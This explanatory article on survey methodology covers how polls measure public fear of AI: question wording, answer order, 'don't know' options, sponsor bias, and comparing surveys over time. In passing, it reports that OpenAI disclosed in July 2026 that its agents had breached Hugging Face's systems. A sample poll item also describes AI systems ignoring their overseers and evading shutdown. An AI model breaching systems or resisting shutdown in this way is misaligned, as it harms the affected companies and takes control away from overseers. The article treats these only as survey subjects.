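Critics have long complained that describing AI systems with human verbs such as "think" and "decide" makes the public overestimate them. If so, a poll question about AI that "wants" or "refuses" something would inflate fear of loss of control. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the complaint with a randomised experiment. They recruited Americans through the online platform Prolific and analysed responses from the 815 who passed a reading test.

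Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of news and explanatory articles, and answered questions again. The articles described either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems such as Netflix's. Half the groups read a human-like version, for example that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". In the same passage, the other half read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". With the two technologies pooled, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The 12 included agreement that humans may lose control of AI, although the result on that question for language models alone was inconclusive.

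A fifth group, of 97 people, did change their views after reading unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. They judged AI's effect on society much less favourably and trusted safety testing less. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, the number of times more probable the data are if the reading changed views than if it didn't. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. The safety testing result is less certain than it looks, because participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading, and Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers. The main comparison doesn't have this problem, because every group answered the same questions.

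The experiment varied what people read before the survey and kept the survey questions the same. Its results are therefore more reassuring about an article that a respondent saw last week than about a human-like verb in the question itself. It also measured only a single sitting. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still suggests that such language could make speculative dangers vivid, but calls for more evidence that it does.

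*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophes without lowering concern about current harms. If a poll asks people to rate each threat separately, an alarming introduction should therefore raise the rating of the threat it describes and leave the others roughly unchanged. If people must choose one threat, the same introduction would also reduce the share choosing the others, even if concern about those had not fallen.

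Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong story to tell. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and can't relate such a story to themselves, and that near-term harms raise concern more. They wrote as communicators looking for messages that mobilise the public. Pollsters can take their argument as a warning that questions about job loss and human extinction differ in how readily people think about the danger, as well as in its size.

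### The order of questions and answers

On a screen or on paper, people in a hurry tend to take the first acceptable answer, so options near the top are chosen more often. On the telephone, they best remember the options read last, so they choose those more often. Both effects are usually small for people with firm views and larger for unfamiliar subjects and long lists.

AP-NORC (2026) guards against bias from the order of both items and answers. In February 2026 it asked 1,133 adults, nearly all of them online, how concerned they were that the nuclear programmes of four countries posed a direct threat to the United States. Fifty-two percent were extremely or very concerned about Russia, 51 percent about North Korea, 49 percent about China and 48 percent about Iran. With figures this close, a fixed order could have decided which country came first. AP-NORC put the countries in random order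 for each respondent and reversed the answer scale for half the sample, so that some saw "extremely concerned" first and others "not concerned at all". Respondents may still be drawn to the first answer, but reversing the scale makes this work in both directions, so that it largely cancels out in the total.

IST did not randomise the order of the threats its practitioners saw. If a tenth of respondents simply ticked the first three threats on a list of eight, and two threats each had a true share of 39 percent among everyone else, a threat among the first three would get 45 percent (0.9 × 39 + 10) and one further down 35 percent (0.9 × 39), turning a tie into a ten-point lead. With a random order, the careless answers would be spread evenly and both threats would get about 39 percent. For position alone to explain the 21-point lead of misuse over disinformation, about a fifth of the practitioners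 would have had to tick without reading, which is hard to believe of people who spent up to 50 minutes on the survey. Position could more easily explain the order of the threats below the top two.

Some lists of answers should not be fully shuffled. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) includes a question on whether AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew swapped the first two answers at random and always kept "equally" last, where it makes sense. *Appendix B*, from a 2018 survey by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes another method for long lists. Each respondent saw only five global risks, drawn at random, and so had less reason to tire.

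Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. In the printed order of AIPI's June 2026 poll, voters rated Joe Biden and Donald Trump just before the first AI question, which may have put them in a partisan mood. They said whether AI made them more excited or concerned only after 13 questions that raised threats such as bioweapons and loss of control. Fifty-six percent were concerned and 18 percent excited. When AIPI asked a similar question near the start of its earlier survey, 58 percent were concerned and 17 percent excited, so the order seems to have done little harm, at least on this subject. It is still safer to ask general questions before specific ones.

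### "Don't know"

AP-NORC's February poll also shows how many people will say they have no opinion if the pollster offers that option. When AP-NORC asked how much people trusted various institutions to help scam victims, it told them they could say they didn't know enough. Eighteen percent did so for social media companies and 42 percent for cryptocurrency exchanges. When it asked how much responsibility social media companies have for preventing scams, without offering that option, 1 percent said they didn't know. This was not a split-sample test, but the difference in subject is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

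Without a "don't know" option, undecided respondents have to choose one of the answers listed. AIPI's earlier survey asked whether progress in AI should go faster or slower, with no other options, and 83 percent chose slower. In the same survey, 50 percent agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", 33 percent disagreed and 17 percent weren't sure. The two figures needn't match, because "slower" is a milder wish than "stopped". But the first question also had no answer for people who were content with the present pace. When a March 2023 poll by Public First offered that choice, 39 percent wanted to continue at about the same pace and 33 percent wanted to slow down, according to AI Impacts.

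People probably know least about AI's effects on national security. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and again in 2023. The officials most often answered "don't know" about AI's effect on international conflicts (26 percent) and on the probability of a war between great powers (24 percent). If elected officials are this unsure, a public poll that makes every respondent rank three threats to national security contains many guesses, which Rethink Priorities calls "pseudo-opinions".

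Some people will choose "not sure" to get through the survey faster, and offering the option can also distort comparisons between groups. On AIPI's question about national security tests, 64 percent of men and 55 percent of women were in favour, but 22 percent of women weren't sure, compared with 14 percent of men. Among those who gave an opinion, 74 percent of men and about 71 percent of women were in favour, so more than half of the gender gap came from more women being unsure. Pollsters should offer "not sure", publish the share who choose it, and check whether it accounts for the differences they report.

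### What sponsors choose to ask

AIPI said openly in its founding press release that it wanted "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it hoped to use the results to pressure lawmakers. This doesn't make the results false, and the institute deserves credit for publishing its full wording in 2026 and for attaching objections to most of its policy questions. But it also chose which subjects to ask about. In its eight questions about oversight, concentrated power comes up only in the critics' arguments, as the government gaining too much influence over AI companies. No question let voters say they feared the companies' power over the government.

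ARI's poll is more one-sided. None of its ten questions mentions a downside of regulation. One asked voters to choose between a Treasury secretary who promised "to make sure that things stay safe" and a former White House adviser who wanted to "let the private sector cook". Seventy-one percent chose the Treasury secretary. The same share wanted the law to require independent testing in a plainer question without names, so the slang may not have mattered, but a pollster who wanted to measure support for light regulation would have quoted a better advocate for it.

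Sponsors also decide which polls to publish. AI Impacts warns that Data for Progress, an advocacy pollster, may decide whether to release a survey based on its results. Outsiders can't see unpublished polls, which is a reason to give more weight to questions that a university or news organisation asks at regular intervals.

### Rewriting a flawed question

In June 2026 AIPI asked voters for a single answer to a statement that, as AI becomes more powerful, there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems", and that Congress should ensure the risk gets attention. Eighty-four percent agreed, 7 percent disagreed and 10 percent weren't sure.

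A poll item stating that an AI risk is serious and that Congress should prepare for it contains two claims. Some respondents may think the risk is serious but want Congress to stay out of it, while others may think it is remote but still want Congress to prepare. Neither group can answer accurately. A poll about threats doesn't need to ask about Congress, so that part can be cut.

The remaining statement still asserts what the pollster wants to find out, and people who agree with most statements will agree with this one. Asking "How serious is the risk, if any, of losing control of AI systems?" solves both problems. The words "if any" make it acceptable to answer that there is no risk.

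"Losing control" is still vague. It could mean a chatbot giving rude answers, people slowly handing decisions over to AI, or a system nobody can switch off. The pollster has to choose one and describe it, such as "AI systems ignore the people in charge of them, and nobody can shut the systems down". The question also needs to state a time period and mention national security, or respondents will make their own assumptions about both.

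Finally, a score for one threat means little by itself, so the others should stand next to it in sentences of similar length and plainness:

**How serious a threat, if any, is each of these to US national security in the next ten years?**

- Terrorists or a hostile government use AI to attack the United States.
- An AI system makes a mistake during a military operation, and many people die.
- AI systems ignore the people in charge of them, and nobody can shut the systems down.
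- A few AI companies become so powerful that the US government can no longer make them obey the law.

The answers would be "very serious", "somewhat serious", "not very serious", "not a threat" and "not sure". The four items would appear in random order, and half the respondents would see the scale reversed, with "not sure" last for everyone.

The new version isn't perfect, because respondents have to weigh likelihood against damage in their heads and "ignore" is a human-like verb, although Hou and colleagues' results suggest that the verb matters little. A pollster could give the original statement to a random half of 1,000 people and the new item to the other half. If 70 percent of the second group called the threat very or somewhat serious, the 14-point gap would be well outside its margin of error of about 5 points before any design effect, which would show that the rewriting as a whole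 had an effect. To learn which change was responsible, the pollster would have to give the two halves versions that differ in only one respect, such as the sentence about Congress.

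## Comparing groups and dates

A split sample isolates the effect of wording because pollsters randomly assign respondents to each version. People who quote polls usually want to compare groups or dates, such as officials with the public or this year with last year, and have only separate surveys to use. Results from two surveys are comparable if the pollsters asked the same question, offered the same answers, drew similar samples and published their interview dates. For comparisons between groups, the dates should also match.

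Breakdowns inside a single poll, such as men against women, meet most of these conditions automatically. Separate polls often don't, and their sampling errors add up as those of two halves of a split sample do. If m₁ and m₂ are the margins of error of two polls, then

margin for the change = √( m₁² + m₂² )

Two polls with margins of 3.5 points can't reliably detect a change of less than about 4.9 points.

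### Practitioners against the public

IST's survey and the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll have almost nothing in common. The gap between IST's 72 percent for adversarial misuse and the 52 percent who chose humans over AI agents in the Quinnipiac poll therefore doesn't show that practitioners are 20 points more worried about misuse than the public.

| | IST | Quinnipiac University Poll |
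|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Threats to US national security | Harm to humanity |
| Answers | Rank three from a longer list | Choose humans or AI agents |
| Whom the percentage counts | Everyone who ranked misuse first, second or third | Everyone who chose humans |
| Respondents | 111 practitioners, found through contacts | 1,202 adults, found by random dialling |
| Dates | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | 24 to 27 September 2026 |

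The same people could produce both figures. Suppose 52 out of 100 people consider misuse the greatest threat and another 20 rank it second or third. Misuse would get 72 percent in a poll that counts top-three rankings and 52 percent in a poll that asks only for the greatest threat.

Despite these differences, misuse still came first in both surveys, although the alternatives were not the same. The practitioners chose it over a list that included disinformation and flaws in AI systems, while the public chose it over only one alternative, autonomous agents. Pollsters could make a proper comparison cheaply by adding the Quinnipiac question to the next survey of practitioners.

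### Experts and voters in 2023

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked both groups the same questions within the same three weeks in October 2023. The results are too old to show what either group thinks now, but the study is still a useful example of how to run the comparison and of what can go wrong even when the questions match.

The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at the three leading machine learning conferences and offered them $50 for a ten-minute survey. Of these, 120 agreed to take part and 118 finished. The researchers also recruited 400 registered American voters online and kept 396, after removing four who failed every attention check. For each of 18 scenarios, respondents used sliders to rate how likely it was within "a decade or two", from 0 to 100 percent, and how great its impact would be, from negligible to catastrophic. Each person saw the scenarios in a random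 order.

Voters rated the risks higher than the experts did for both likelihood and impact, and the gap was about twice as large for impact. The two groups agreed much more about how the risks compared with one another. Both considered existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging.

The misuse scenarios were a terrorist attack with a biological or chemical weapon made with the help of AI, a terrorist attack with autonomous weapons, and major cyberattacks on civilians. Voters generally gave higher ratings than the experts, and the gap was wider for misuse than for the other risks, in both impact and likelihood. The evidence is much stronger for the difference in impact. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open whether the experts were complacent or the voters were alarmed by an emotive subject like terrorism.

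The accident scenarios were a safety system failure that kills many people, and a society that can no longer tell what is true because it trusts AI too much. Experts and voters both placed accidents around the middle for likelihood and impact. The researchers report no extra gap between the two groups like the one for misuse.

The geopolitical scenarios were a war between the United States and China growing out of an AI arms race, a shift in global power that favours authoritarian governments, and information warfare. The experts who expected war or authoritarianism to do great damage tended to expect the same of catastrophes such as human extinction. This link was weaker among voters. Voters who thought geopolitical risks likely also tended to think misuse and catastrophes likely, whereas the experts mostly judged these likelihoods separately. Voters may see one danger as leading to another,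 or their answers may reflect the general worry about AI that ran through nearly all the answers in the Clearer Thinking study.

These classes don't correspond directly to misuse, accidental harm and concentration of power. Information warfare is deliberate harm, so it belongs with misuse. Concentration of power is split between the economic class, as "monopolies and centralization of power", and the geopolitical class, as the rise of authoritarian states. The anonymised answers are public, so someone could regroup the scenarios and directly compare how people saw the three threats in 2023.

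The experts and voters also differed in nationality, age and sex. The experts came from around the world, their average age was 32, and 99 of the 118 were men. The voters were all American, with an average age of 44, and nearly half were women. These differences may explain some of the gap between the two groups. A fairer test of expertise would compare the American experts with voters of the same age and sex, but the voter sample is too small to divide that way. Its design effect was 2.8, so its 396 respondents gave about as much precision as 141 people in a simple random sample.

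The experts' email invitation had the subject line "Survey on Societal-Scale AI Risks", while the advertisement to voters was for a "Survey About Societal Issues". If the email mainly attracted experts who were already worried, the true gap between the groups was wider than the study found.

Defining "expert" differently can reverse the result. In November 2022 the Harris Poll surveyed 2,050 American adults for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. The pollster also put some of the same statements to a separate sample of 200 people who work in technology and follow it closely. According to MITRE (2023), 89 percent of these "tech experts" were concerned about deepfakes and other artificial content, a risk close to misuse, compared with 77 percent of the public.

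However, the tech experts agreed more often than the public with all eight statements that MITRE reports for both groups, including that today's AI is "safe and secure" (66 percent of tech experts and 48 percent of the public). Since they agreed more with both alarming and reassuring statements, they may just hold more opinions or be readier to say yes. The gap on deepfakes is too weak to show that experts fear misuse more, and the 2023 study is too old and narrow to show that they fear it less.

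### Misuse from 2021 to 2023

The MITRE surveys are one of the few series in which a pollster asked about misuse more than once. In October 2021 and November 2022, the Harris Poll asked Americans how concerned they were about five aspects of AI, including "AI being used for malicious intent". The report on the 2022 survey shows concern about malicious use falling from 82 to 78 percent. But MITRE (2022), the original report on the 2021 survey, gives the 2021 figure as 75 percent, which would make the change a rise.

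| Very or somewhat concerned about | 2021, first published | 2021, as republished | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 75% | 82% | 78% |
| Lack of transparency | 72% | 79% | 69% |
| AI controlling core infrastructure | 69% | 77% | 63% |
| AI controlling vehicles | 69% | 76% | 64% |
| Social bias | 65% | 73% | 62% |

The likely explanation is that MITRE changed the base, the group of people from which a pollster calculates a percentage, by leaving out those who didn't answer. In the original report, the four possible ratings for malicious use add up to 91 percent, so about 9 percent of respondents apparently gave no rating. Dividing 75 by 91 gives 82 percent, and the same calculation reproduces the other four republished figures. Concern about misuse fell by four points if MITRE calculated the 2022 figures in the same way, but rose by three if those figures include everybody.

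In 2021, malicious use led the two items about AI controlling things, which come closest to accidents, by five or six points on either base. In 2022 it led them by 14 or 15 points, so its lead grew whatever happened to the level of concern.

The series then stops. In July 2023 the Harris Poll surveyed 2,063 adults, and MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) reports that 80 percent worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and 78 percent about identity theft. The 78 percent matches the 2022 figure for malicious use, but the questions differ, so it doesn't show that concern about misuse held steady. MITRE did repeat the statement that AI is safe and secure, and agreement fell from 48 to 39 percent. The share who believed AI is ready for critical uses in defence and national security fell from 54 to 46 percent. ChatGPT came out between these two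 surveys, so they cover the start of the public's experience with chatbots and are weak evidence of opinion in 2026.

### Repeated questions in 2026

In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March 2026, 55 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 53 percent in September 2025. The polls' margins of error were 3.3 and 3.5 points, which gives a margin of 4.8 points for the change, so the two-point rise could easily be chance. The figure was 44 percent in April 2025, and the 11-point rise since then is too large to dismiss as chance. Both this rise and the change Fox News found between 2019 and 2026 on Big Tech and big government come from repeated questions.

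The March and September polls on concern should not be compared, because they asked different questions. In March, 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned "about AI". In September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The seven-point difference doesn't show that the public became less concerned, since someone can be concerned about AI because of jobs without expecting it to threaten human survival. The best way to avoid this mistake is to print the full question above the list of dates and results, as the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) does in its trend tables.

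Quinnipiac's release for March reports no question about humans and AI agents, so the 52 to 33 percent result can't show a trend. If Quinnipiac asks the question again in the same words, the two results can be compared.

The two waves of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey are better suited to measuring change, because 1,241 people took part in both. Annenberg interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July.

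When the same people answer a poll twice, differences between individuals largely cancel out, which makes the estimated change more precise. In Annenberg's survey, the share who expected AI's effect on the United States to be negative went from 41.9 to 39.5 percent. Annenberg's range for the change is −7.2 to +2.4 points if the waves are treated as separate samples, and −5.1 to +2.3, about a quarter narrower, if only the people who answered twice are counted. Both ranges include zero, so there is no good evidence that this expectation changed. But opposition to new data centres near the respondent's home rose from 48.9 to 60.6 percent, far more than chance would produce. People can turn against one consequence of AI within months while their general expectations barely change, so a poll about data centres is a poor measure of fear of AI.

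Annenberg also asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, but divided the list between the waves. In the spring, the share of people expecting a negative effect on American competition with China was 37.7 points larger than the share expecting a positive one. In the summer, the same difference for the accuracy of online news was 39 points. Annenberg warns against reading the 13 areas as a single ranking. For example, the 1.3-point gap between these two results, measured in different months, can't establish which area worries people more. None of the 13 areas directly covers misuse, accidents or concentration of power.

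### The July 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IST's survey had closed six days earlier, while the Quinnipiac University Poll, CBS News and Reuters/Ipsos interviewed people in September. The news ought to have made people more afraid of AI systems acting outside their instructions, and it seems possible to measure the effect by comparing IST's results with the September polls.

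The polls can't show whether the news changed opinion about such accidents, because no published question about them was asked both before and after it. IST's practitioners ranked ceding agency to AI joint third, and in September the public was more worried about humans than about AI agents by 19 points. The difference between these results could reflect who answered and what they were asked to compare, as well as the news. The share choosing AI agents was 33 percent in September and could have been higher or lower in June.

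The result on the repeated question about day-to-day harm changed by −2 points from March to September, give or take 4.8, so a rise of more than about three points is unlikely. The summer's news evidently did not cause a large, lasting jump in general pessimism about AI, unless something else pushed opinion the other way. But an AI agent breaking into a technology company may frighten people without changing what they expect from AI in their daily lives.

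Annenberg's second wave ended on 19 July, so both of its waves came before the disclosure and make a good baseline. If Annenberg asked the same panel the same questions again, it could measure how general attitudes had changed since, but it would need a new question to measure views on accidents.

Researchers could also compare early and late answers within a single survey that was under way when the news broke, provided it included a suitable question. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults that ran from 5 July to 1 August. If people answered at an even pace, about 2,900 did so before 21 July and 2,200 on or after it. For a question on which opinion divides evenly, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be about 2.8 points before any design effect. Researchers would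 also have to check that the groups were alike, because early respondents may differ from late ones, and pollsters filling quotas for age or region often reach the hardest-to-find groups last.

IST could also ask its 111 practitioners the ranking question again. About 43 of them put ceding agency in their top three. If 15 others now added it and 3 dropped it, the share would rise from 39 to 50 percent. If people were only wavering at random, each change would be equally likely to be an addition or a removal, and a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Differences in who took part couldn't explain the change, since the respondents would be the same.

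Even that would show that the practitioners had changed their minds, but not why. Reports of other agent incidents, the Anthropic researcher's resignation and the AI companies' call for a slowdown had all come later, by late September, and any of them could have made someone more afraid of accidents.

### AI on general threat lists

Chapman University in California asks Americans each year how afraid they are of a long list of things, from influenza to nuclear weapons, and the list includes AI. In the 2026 survey, AI harming the political process ranked third, with 51.9 percent afraid or very afraid of it, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, with 49.7 percent. NORC interviewed 1,221 adults online for the survey from 7 to 21 April, according to the Greek outlet Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. The margin of error is 3.79 points, and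 the order from third to tenth place is uncertain, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*.

Chapman University asked about AI before 2026, although Popular Science reports that it first did so that year. Fear of AI replacing people in the workforce stood at 46.8 percent in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) and at 49.2 percent in *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), where it ranked 17th. In 2026 it was in the top 25 but outside the top ten, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The AI fears in the 2026 top ten were new survey items, so their ranking doesn't show that any existing fear of AI had grown.

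Several other leading fears had fallen since 2025. Fear of corrupt government officials, which has always ranked first, fell from 69.1 to 61.1 percent, and fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill fell from 58.9 to 51.8 percent, although fear of another world war rose from 55.3 to 58 percent. On the 2025 list, 51.9 percent would have ranked 13th and 49.7 percent 17th. No obvious event would make Americans so much less afraid of illness in the family, so part of the decline may come from a change in the sample or the questionnaire.

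A high rank for AI on such a list doesn't show whether people most fear misuse, accidents or concentration of power, because Chapman's AI items describe what AI might damage but not how. Someone who fears for the political process may be thinking of foreign deepfakes, chatbots that give voters the wrong polling date, or AI companies buying influence over Congress. Much of the fear of misuse probably shows up under other items. Cyber-terrorism ranked fourth in 2025 and biological warfare 12th, and someone who fears AI mainly because it could help with either would have good reason to choose those instead.

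Lists of national security threats have the same problem. The Reagan Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, surveyed 1,555 Americans about foreign policy from 26 May to 3 June. In its published results, the AI item is China developing more advanced AI than the United States, one of many worries listed about China. It worried 62 percent of adults under 30 and 84 percent of those aged 65 and over. The item measures fear of losing a race, which could lead to misuse or concentration of power, and does not cover accidents.

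In November the institute asked 2,508 people to name the single greatest threat to the United States. The answers that Daily Sabah's *Israel loses ground as US opposition to arms shipments surges* (2026) reports are all countries, with China at 36 percent, Russia at 21 and Iran at 13. Someone who expects a Chinese cyberattack planned by AI would naturally answer "China", so even a well-founded fear of misuse would not add to the share naming AI.

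Voters can also have an extreme fear of AI and still rank it low as an issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, held from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2 percent who did both. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly any more likely than other voters to name AI as a top issue, at roughly one in 14 compared with about one in 18.
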